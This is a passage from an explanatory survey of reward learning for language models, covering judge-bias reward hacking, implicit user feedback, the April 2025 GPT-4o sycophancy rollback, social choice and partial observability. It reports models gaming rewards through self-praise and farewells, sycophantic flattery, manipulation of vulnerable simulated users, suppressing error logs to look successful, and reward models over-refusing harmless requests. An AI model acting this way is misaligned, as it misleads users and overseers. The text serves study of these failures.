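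The feature might be particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed layout. The policy trains on the total of the ordinary score and the bonus, but the researchers track the two separately. This lets them see when the bonus starts to rise without any improvement in the ordinary score, which is their measure of quality.

Each of eight training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model used one of two sets of prompts and gave a bonus for one of four features. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the runs. In one of them, training on medical prompts with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

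Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On each set of prompts, it began sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers early in training. Ordinary training already favours such a feature, so the policy produces it often enough to receive the bonus. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took the longest to be exploited. A short pilot run could therefore miss a bias that the policy exploits later. This pattern comes from only six runs, so it is suggestive at best.

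Wang and colleagues also built a program that searches training logs for the start of exploitation without being given the feature that earns the bonus. It uses a language model to compare early and late answers, identify what may have changed, and narrow down when the change began. The best version found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off from the reference by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined answers one step at a time missed exploitation in three of the six runs, because self-praise in an answer may look normal until someone compares it with earlier answers.

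A designer could use CHERRL to test a remedy for reward hacking, such as dropout, against a bias whose effect is known. CHERRL doesn't prevent reward hacking itself, and Wang and colleagues leave remedies to future work. Success in such a test would be limited evidence that the remedy works with a real judge, which has many biases at once. The ordinary judge that measures quality in CHERRL is also a language model with its own biases.

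## Learning a reward from what users do

Annotators and AI judges assess answers to other people's questions, but the people who asked also leave evidence of whether an answer helped. A user might tap a thumbs-up, copy the answer into a document, complain in the next message or close the app. Researchers call this implicit feedback, meaning evidence that people leave while using a product rather than as hired judges. It costs almost nothing to collect, but it is often ambiguous. A user may leave because they found what they needed or because they gave up, and may stay because they are enjoying the conversation or still waiting for a correct answer.

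### Satisfied users who don't react

A log of reactions mixes together whether users were satisfied and whether they bothered to react. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate the two:

chance of a reaction = chance of satisfaction × chance that a satisfied user reacts

The second probability depends on the kind of answer. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a line of casual conversation, even when they like it a lot.

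Suppose satisfied users react to factual answers 10 per cent of the time and to conversational answers 2 per cent of the time. A chatbot gives 1,000 answers of each kind:

| | Factual | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 500 | 800 |
| Chance that a satisfied user reacts | 10% | 2% |
| Reactions | 50 | 16 |
| Reactions divided by that chance | 500 | 800 |

A reward model trained to treat every answer without a reaction as a failure scores factual answers about three times as high as conversational ones, even though the conversational answers satisfied more people. Dividing each reaction by the chance that a satisfied user reacts corrects this, because a reaction to a factual answer then counts as 10 satisfied users and a reaction to a conversational answer counts as 50.

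The designer has to know how often satisfied users react, which the log doesn't contain. Sixteen reactions are consistent with 800 satisfied users who react 2 per cent of the time, but also with 400 who react 4 per cent of the time, in which case the factual answers were better after all. Asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied would help but take extra work. The correction also assumes that only satisfied users react, but someone might copy a bad answer to complain about it. If one group of users reacts less than others and likes different answers, the correction still gives its preferences too little weight. Large weights also magnify random variation, so the typical variation of about 4 reactions between batches changes the estimate by 200 satisfied users.

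Wang and colleagues' own method, ImplicitRM, estimates both chances from the log. With the numbers above, a conversational answer that got no reaction still has an 80 per cent chance of having satisfied the user, so ImplicitRM counts it as 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure. It then updates both estimates and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased if both estimates are correct. This is a strong assumption, because the log determines only the product of the two chances.

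Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known labels, simulating which satisfied users would react. On HelpSteer, a reward model that did not correct for satisfied users who don't react explained 12 per cent of the variation in the true labels, one that divided by the chance of reacting explained 6 per cent, and ImplicitRM explained 31 per cent. Dividing helped slightly on the other two datasets, where ImplicitRM was again clearly best. Wang and colleagues attribute dividing's poor result on HelpSteer to the version they tested, which still treats missing reactions as failures. The lowest reaction rate they tried for satisfied users was 10 per cent, far higher than in some real products.

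### Training a chatbot on Love reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can react to an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about 0.1 per cent of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts as a reward. They preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts were more closely associated with continued use of the chatbot. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that the answers made people stay, since people who already like chatbots may both react and return more.

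Their 8-billion-parameter reward model takes up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimates the chance that the latest answer will get a Love reaction. They trained it on a million answers, adding enough Loved answers to bring their share to 10 per cent. They labelled every other answer zero and didn't correct for satisfied users who didn't react. Each reaction also applies to a single answer, with no second answer to the same prompt for comparison. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues kept only one answer from each pair in an ordinary comparison dataset. The resulting reward model was only about 3 per cent less accurate.

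The model predicted reactions well. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when real users tried those versions. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, which seldom get Love reactions. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to preserve the justified ones.

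They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on three reward models, each with its own prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on Love varied. At least a million prompts from real users went to each version:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
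| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. The gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version suggests that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

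The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also learned to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a Love reaction, because people often react as they leave. When a user typed gibberish, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one of their examples, the moderate version answers a greeting by saying that it was nice chatting. They suggest, but haven't tested, counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high.

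### Using the signals only to rank answers

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that another team at Meta built for the AI characters people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, measured by how many people used the characters (breadth) and how much each active user interacted with them (depth). The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or thumb, or write feedback.

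Version 12 failed. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, when 50 to 65 per cent was normal for successful versions. One trained on internal traffic preferred them only 43.7 per cent of the time. In a week-long test with users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the first reward model. They don't separate out the role of reactions and other user signals in this failure, so their stronger argument against optimising those signals directly is a list of four biases:

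- Users often skip the thumbs-up for a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The reward model therefore favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- Users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict reactions by recognising the use, without assessing the answer.
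- The reward model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns and too little to the latest answer.

Nie and colleagues kept two of the signals, continuing and thumbs-up, for ranking candidate answers. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The predicted user signals count as additional scores. Since all the candidates follow the same conversation, differences between uses and the mood of earlier turns should largely cancel out. The first two biases remain, because one candidate may be a clarifying question and another a farewell. Ranking also limits the damage because it can only select from answers that existing models write, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing the policy towards whatever scores well.

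Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. These gains reflect the whole process, including the annotators' comparisons and a new ability to generate images, so they don't show how much the user signals contributed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, fully released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward,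 which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

A small change in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Suppose the candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while the flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If predicted thumbs-up has 20 per cent of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.82. At 25 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.825 to 0.80.

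Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in the reward.

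By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and offer some users an early trial. OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account separates the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes, so the episode doesn't show that thumbs-up data alone caused the sycophancy.

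### What users can add

Users supply far more feedback than a company could buy, and they know what they were trying to do. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on people's follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, about 82 per cent expressed no explicit feedback, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. Filtering the conversations still left 186,000 usable examples. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style can mislead a judge, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 per cent, compared with 54.0 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons. It did worse than the larger model on RewardBench, scoring 86.0 against 95.1. With the dataset size held fixed, drawing on ten times as many users produced a better reward model, which suggests that variety among users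 is itself useful.

Users also notice errors that a language model misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without feedback. When they planted the faults and simulated the feedback, a small model fixed 78 per cent with feedback and 43 per cent without. With complaints from real conversations, it fixed 53 per cent with feedback and 26 per cent without. In the real cases where only the revision with feedback solved the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 54 per cent of the time for the small model and 34 per cent for a larger one. The figures for real conversations are uncertain because the automatic check for whether a problem was solved agreed poorly with a person's judgement (κ = 0.24). The check agreed much better with the person on planted faults (0.81), and there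 the judge still chose the corrected answer only 55 per cent of the time for the larger model.

This may help explain why earlier results were mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of users' feedback improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that evaluation by AI judges hides part of the benefit.

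How users read an answer carries information about their preferences. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), reward models that used only the text predicted users' preferences with an accuracy of about 0.55, regardless of model size. Measures of reading behaviour were more informative than answer length. These measures can help label an answer that someone has read, but they can't score a new answer during training.

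User data also reflects changes in what people want from a product. Nie and colleagues trained one model on prompts from the latest version's users and another on prompts from earlier versions. Depth was 10.6 per cent higher and breadth 1.6 per cent higher with the model trained on recent prompts.

### When approval and benefit come apart

Peng and colleagues found that people often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a request, which caused good refusals to be labelled as bad. They had a language model correct 572 of these labels, out of 186,000 in the training data. In tests where refusing was right, a 4-billion-parameter reward model was 28.5 per cent accurate when trained without the corrections and 90.4 per cent accurate when trained with them. But the reward model went from favouring too many answers to favouring too many refusals, and its accuracy on harmless requests that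 should be answered fell from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent.

Users can also like an answer that harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more, although its answers made them less inclined to act prosocially.

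*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a similar pattern in real use, classifying conversations by whether an AI model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when the model had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions, but still above average when it had distorted their beliefs. One explanation is that people notice a regretted action more easily than a false belief (the next section covers evaluators who are misled). The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

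Average approval can also hide harm to a few users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of them were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Vulnerable users may be harder to identify in real life, but a company that tracks only average approval would have little chance of noticing the manipulation.

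OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight after the GPT-4o episode. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, are much harder to predict from individual answers. These signals may also reward sycophancy, as a thumbs-up does, since participants in the sycophancy experiments were more willing to use the sycophantic model again.

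## What more feedback cannot settle

More feedback reduces the errors caused by having too little, but other errors remain however much the designer collects, because different rewards would have produced exactly the same feedback. The reward is then only partially identifiable, meaning that the data narrow it down to a group of rewards but not to a single one. This matters only if the rewards in the group would lead the agent to behave differently.

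### Rewards that produce the same feedback

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward would leave the data the same for each of the main kinds of feedback. They assumed unlimited data from people who follow the usual formulas for noisy choice.

Potential shaping, the safe kind of reward shaping from the first section, is one such change. With discounting, it adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each move, where Φ is a state's potential and is zero wherever the task ends. Suppose a robot starts in a hallway and has to pass through a doorway to reach a charger, which ends the task. The original reward is 10 for reaching the charger, and γ is 0.9. The shaped reward gives the doorway a potential of 5 and the other two places a potential of 0:

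| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway to doorway | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Doorway to charger | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Doorway back to hallway | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Waiting in the doorway | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |

Going straight to the charger has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped one. Stepping into the doorway and back has a return of zero under both. Every complete trajectory from the hallway has the same return under both rewards, so comparing complete trajectories can't distinguish them. Demonstrations can't either, because the potential shifts the value of every action in a given state by the same amount. Both rewards lead to the same best policy, so this ambiguity is harmless.

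Comparisons of short clips can reveal the difference between the original and shaped rewards. Given a clip of the robot moving to the doorway and one of it waiting in the hallway, a person who judges by the original reward chooses at random, while a person who judges by the shaped reward picks the move 99 per cent of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of clips determine the reward for every possible move. The proof assumes that the clips vary in length and that people judge by the sum of the rewards, so it doesn't cover people who judge by regret.

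Noise in people's comparisons is useful, because error-free comparisons would reveal only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them. Suppose an agent can take a certain outcome worth 5 or toss a coin for either nothing or a prize. Error-free comparisons can show that the prize is worth more than 5, but not whether it is worth more than 10, which it must be for the toss to be the better choice. Skalse and colleagues find that with most other kinds of feedback, including noisy comparisons, the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect the best policy as long as the agent stays in the environment where people gave the feedback.

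### When the environment changes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road worth 0.5 or a shortcut that leads to a park half the time and a market the other half. Under one possible reward, the park and the market are each worth 1, and under another, the park is worth 2 and the market 0. The shortcut is worth 1 on average under both rewards, so a demonstrator takes it equally often, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two rewards.

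Then the park gate closes, so the shortcut always leads to the market. The shortcut is still worth 1 under the even reward, so the robot should take it, but it is worth nothing under the lopsided reward, so the robot should use the main road.

Comparisons could have settled the question in advance. When people compare a trip that ends at the park with one that ends at the market, those with the lopsided reward pick the park 88 per cent of the time, while those with the even reward have no preference. But both trips show the same decision, so the ambiguity remains if people judge the decision instead of the outcome, as in the regret model.

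Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, then for any value, some reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly gives the action that value. The result requires a reward that can vary with the action's outcome. A designer can rule this out by making the reward depend only on the state and the action, but *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that expert behaviour still leaves the potential undetermined, which can also cause harm. If the robot in the hallway learns that pushing forward is worth 4.5 and the door later jams, it can push against the door forever and collect 4.5 each time. The lecture note describes conventions for picking one reward from the group, but a convention gives the right answer only if the demonstrator's reward happens to satisfy it.

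Demonstrations from several environments are a better remedy. Suppose a noisy demonstrator also works in a town where the shortcut leads to the park 80 per cent of the time. The shortcut there is worth 1 under the even reward and 1.6 under the lopsided one, so the demonstrator behaves differently under the two rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses a similar idea for games, where the learning agent's own behaviour creates different environments for the player it observes.

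### Preferences and planning errors

All of these results assume that the designer knows how a person's choices follow from their reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe a person's behaviour, which is all the designer sees, as the result of a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and lapse.

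Take the demonstrator who steers a robot arm close to a bystander. Very different explanations fit equally well:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To finish the task, at any distance from the bystander | Well |
| To finish the task at a safe distance | Well, but forgets about bystanders |
| The exact opposite of finishing the task | So badly that they always pick the worst action for their own aim |
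| Anything at all | By a fixed habit that has nothing to do with what they want |

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. Unlike in the shortcut example, watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because someone who always forgets bystanders acts the same everywhere as someone who doesn't care about them. Nor can an agent avoid the problem by choosing a safe policy, because for any policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

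Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits can reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The fixed-habit explanation is little more than that description, which makes it one of the simplest available. A realistic explanation needs further detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what a person will pay for wine and for chocolate, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer, though they don't prove this. They do prove that reversing both the reward and the planner hardly changes the length in any reasonable programming language, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who pursues their aims from one who has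 the opposite aims and always fails.

To make progress, the designer has to assume something about people that their behaviour can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. For example, the formula with the rationality coefficient β assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This excludes the person who always fails, but it also treats a consistent mistake as a preference.

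*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several less restrictive assumptions. Researchers can build a known bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future, into the planner. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward in two separate steps, and ran into serious practical difficulties. One way to separate the steps is to give people tasks with a known reward, record their mistakes and assume that they make similar mistakes elsewhere. The designer can't check that assumption on the tasks that matter, because the reward there is unknown.

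Asking people what they want is also a way of observing behaviour, and their answers are informative only if they understand their own wishes and report them honestly. That is usually a reasonable assumption, and much weaker than assuming they plan well. The theorem therefore shows that a designer who claims to assume nothing about people has overlooked an assumption, not that learning preferences is hopeless.

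### Means mistaken for ends

Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an agent can behave if its reward confuses means with ends.

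The example has three states: a start, a middle and a goal. An agent that tries to leave the start succeeds at each step with a small probability, here 1 in 15. In the middle it can stay or move on to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the start. The true rewards for the three states are 0, −1 and 20, in that order. The best policy always moves on, so a full cycle takes 17 steps on average (15 at the start and one in each of the other states) and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step.

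Suppose people compare single moves and prefer the one that leads to the state with the higher value, meaning the reward they expect from that state onwards compared with the long-run average of 1.12 per step. The goal gives a reward of 20 in one step and then leads back to the start, so it is worth 20 − 1.12 ≈ 18.9 more than the start. The middle gives a reward of −1 and leads to the goal, so it is worth 18.9 − 1 − 1.12 ≈ 16.8 more than the start.

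| | Start | Middle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |

Marklund and colleagues prove that the usual Bradley-Terry fit learns these values as if they were rewards, apart from a constant. Under the learned reward, an agent that keeps cycling earns (16.8 + 18.9) / 17 = 2.1 per step, while one that stays in the middle earns 16.8. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays in the middle forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. More comparisons would only make the estimate of 16.8 more precise.

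With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of true reward and value. With these numbers, the agent still gets trapped in the middle once value makes up only about 13 per cent of the mixture.

This result is consistent with the finding that an agent can safely use the advantage as a reward, because an advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent is leaving. Staying in the middle has an advantage of −2.12 at every step and moving on has an advantage of 0, so an agent that maximises advantages moves on. The comparisons can't show whether to subtract anything, because both moves in each pair begin in the same state and the subtracted value cancels. The trap appears because the reward model can score only the state where a move ends.

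The confusion between reward and value is dangerous when the agent can't often return to a high-reward state but can easily stay in a low-reward state that leads to it. Both conditions hold in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. In 2018 experiments by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time, because curing the patient would end its reward. They acknowledge that a learned reward in a real task is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, so the theorem explains a risk but doesn't show how common it is.

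### When people disagree

Even if each person's preferences were perfectly clear, a single reward model would still have to combine them. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that researchers have concentrated almost entirely on predicting preferences for new answers and have neglected how to combine conflicting preferences.

Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly prefer answer A, by 1 point, and 40 per cent strongly prefer answer B, by 5 points. B is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and the fitted reward is higher for A by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The choices don't record how strongly each person preferred their answer, so adding more annotators would only make the estimate of the 60 per cent more precise.

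The result reverses if people choose noisily. At β = 1, people who slightly prefer A pick it 73 per cent of the time, while those who strongly prefer B pick B more than 99 per cent of the time. A then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, and the fitted reward favours B. Training annotators to be more consistent could therefore change which answer the fitted reward favours, even if their preferences stay the same.

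When there are more than two answers and annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Without green, blue would have won. The winning answer can therefore depend on which other answers the designer sampled.

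Red is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) recounts a classic criticism of this rule, that it favours bland answers most people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that averaging can erase rare but important preferences, and that annotators who understand the rule can influence the result through their labels.

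The average loss has a limit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the option with the highest Borda count to the best one, with each person's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. It proves that the best option's average satisfaction is at most

( (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) )²

times as high. This is 1.17 at β = 1 but about 25 at β = 10, again because consistent choices hide how strongly people feel. The bound concerns only the average, so a small group could still lose badly.

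A designer can record who made each judgement and fit a separate reward for each group. This may remove the conflict when each user can get their own answer, for example in the tone they prefer. But if one answer must serve everybody, as with a policy on which requests to refuse, somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

People can also agree and all be wrong, because none of them saw what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an evaluator who sees only a log or a summary, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the behaviour by the return expected under that belief. Training then optimises how good the behaviour looks. Unlimited comparisons would make the estimate of how good it looks exact, but would not correct that estimate towards how good the behaviour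 actually is.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user finds out later, and not trying is worth 0. An attempt with errors left visible is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, and an attempt with errors suppressed is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1.

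After a hidden failure, the evaluator sees an empty log, which could also mean that the agent didn't try. If they think the chance of a hidden failure is 25 per cent, they value the empty log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, which is more than the honest attempt. The agent learns to hide errors unless the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is at least as likely as no attempt.

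Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when an agent sacrifices too much of what the user wants to avoid being underestimated. If a successful installation leaves no message and the evaluator suspects that silence means no attempt, the agent learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines the evidence an evaluator sees, the policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults if it is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The same applies to direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same judgements.

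A designer who knows what the evaluator believes can account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. In four tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because more than one reward function still fitted the feedback in that test. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the rewards for the two cases. A reward function that gives a very high value to success with errors suppressed fits the feedback perfectly but would teach the agent to suppress errors.

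Evidence from real systems supports the same conclusion. Lang and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. They also cite 2024 experiments by Carson Denison and colleagues and by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had limited information or time. Lang and colleagues' own tests are much simpler and show only that the theory's predictions hold in small examples.

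The program that fits the reward may also lack information, for instance about what a user believes or intends. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) proves an error bound for a program that has to infer such hidden facts with an imperfect model. More comparisons by people shrink one part of the bound, but they don't change another part, which depends on how accurate the model is.

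Giving the evaluator better evidence therefore helps more than collecting more judgements of the same log. Checking every attempt in full may take too much work, but a designer can combine a few complete checks with many partial ones. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators ask the agent what happened, but this would require truthful answers, and nobody has yet found a way to get them.

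### The objection to a single number

Some critics argue that no single number can represent human values. People can't always put honesty, kindness and freedom on a common scale, and different people would weigh them differently. A score of 0.7 doesn't show whether an answer was kind but misleading or accurate but cruel.

Group preferences are the clearest example. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score. A policy that always writes A is then optimal, although two of the three people prefer C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that a policy that always gives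 the same answer can't reflect a lack of consensus.

One reply is that a reward only has to make acceptable behaviour score highest, and doesn't have to describe anyone's values. The argument by Leike and colleagues in the first section supports this, but a model fitted to conflicting judgements may not make acceptable behaviour score highest.

Another reply draws on decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of a single number. On this view, an agent has to choose something, so it makes trade-offs whether or not anybody writes them down. Critics can answer that real preferences break the conditions. The group above breaks one because its preferences run in a circle, and a person who refuses to rank two careers breaks another.

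A designer can also keep several scores, for example one for each value or group, and combine them only when the agent has to act. Instead of a sum, *Jackpot!* proposes a maximal lottery, which chooses at random with probabilities set so that no alternative would win a majority against it on average. In the circular example it picks each answer a third of the time, and in the colour example it always picks blue. Random choice suits a question of taste better than a question about medicine, where a patient needs the same sound advice every time. Separate scores still involve trade-offs, but they let people see and dispute the weights. In a single fitted reward, the weights depend on the mix of annotators and the answers they happened to compare.

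## Testing a reward model before training on it

Training a policy is slow and expensive, and a faulty reward model can waste the whole run. Cheaper tests can reveal many faults before training starts. The table lists six tests, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | How often the reward model agrees with people on familiar kinds of answers | How it will score the answers that a trained policy writes |
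| Calibration | Whether larger score gaps go with stronger agreement among people | Whether the model can tell good answers from bad ones |
| Small edits | Whether the score responds to a known error, or to a change that shouldn't matter | Biases that nobody thought to test |
| Public benchmark | Where the model is weaker than others | How well it will train a particular policy |
| Best-of-n sampling | Whether the answers it scores highest are really better | How fast a policy will learn from it |
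| Short training run judged by people | Whether this policy improves with this reward model | What happens later in a longer run |

### Tests that need no policy training

To measure accuracy, the designer keeps some comparisons out of training and counts how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. With 400 comparisons and an accuracy of 75 per cent, chance can move the result by about four percentage points either way.

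A reward model's test accuracy also depends on where the answers come from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a public dataset. It ranked 76 per cent of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59 per cent of pairs generated by the policy they were about to train. The test should therefore include the policy's own answers.

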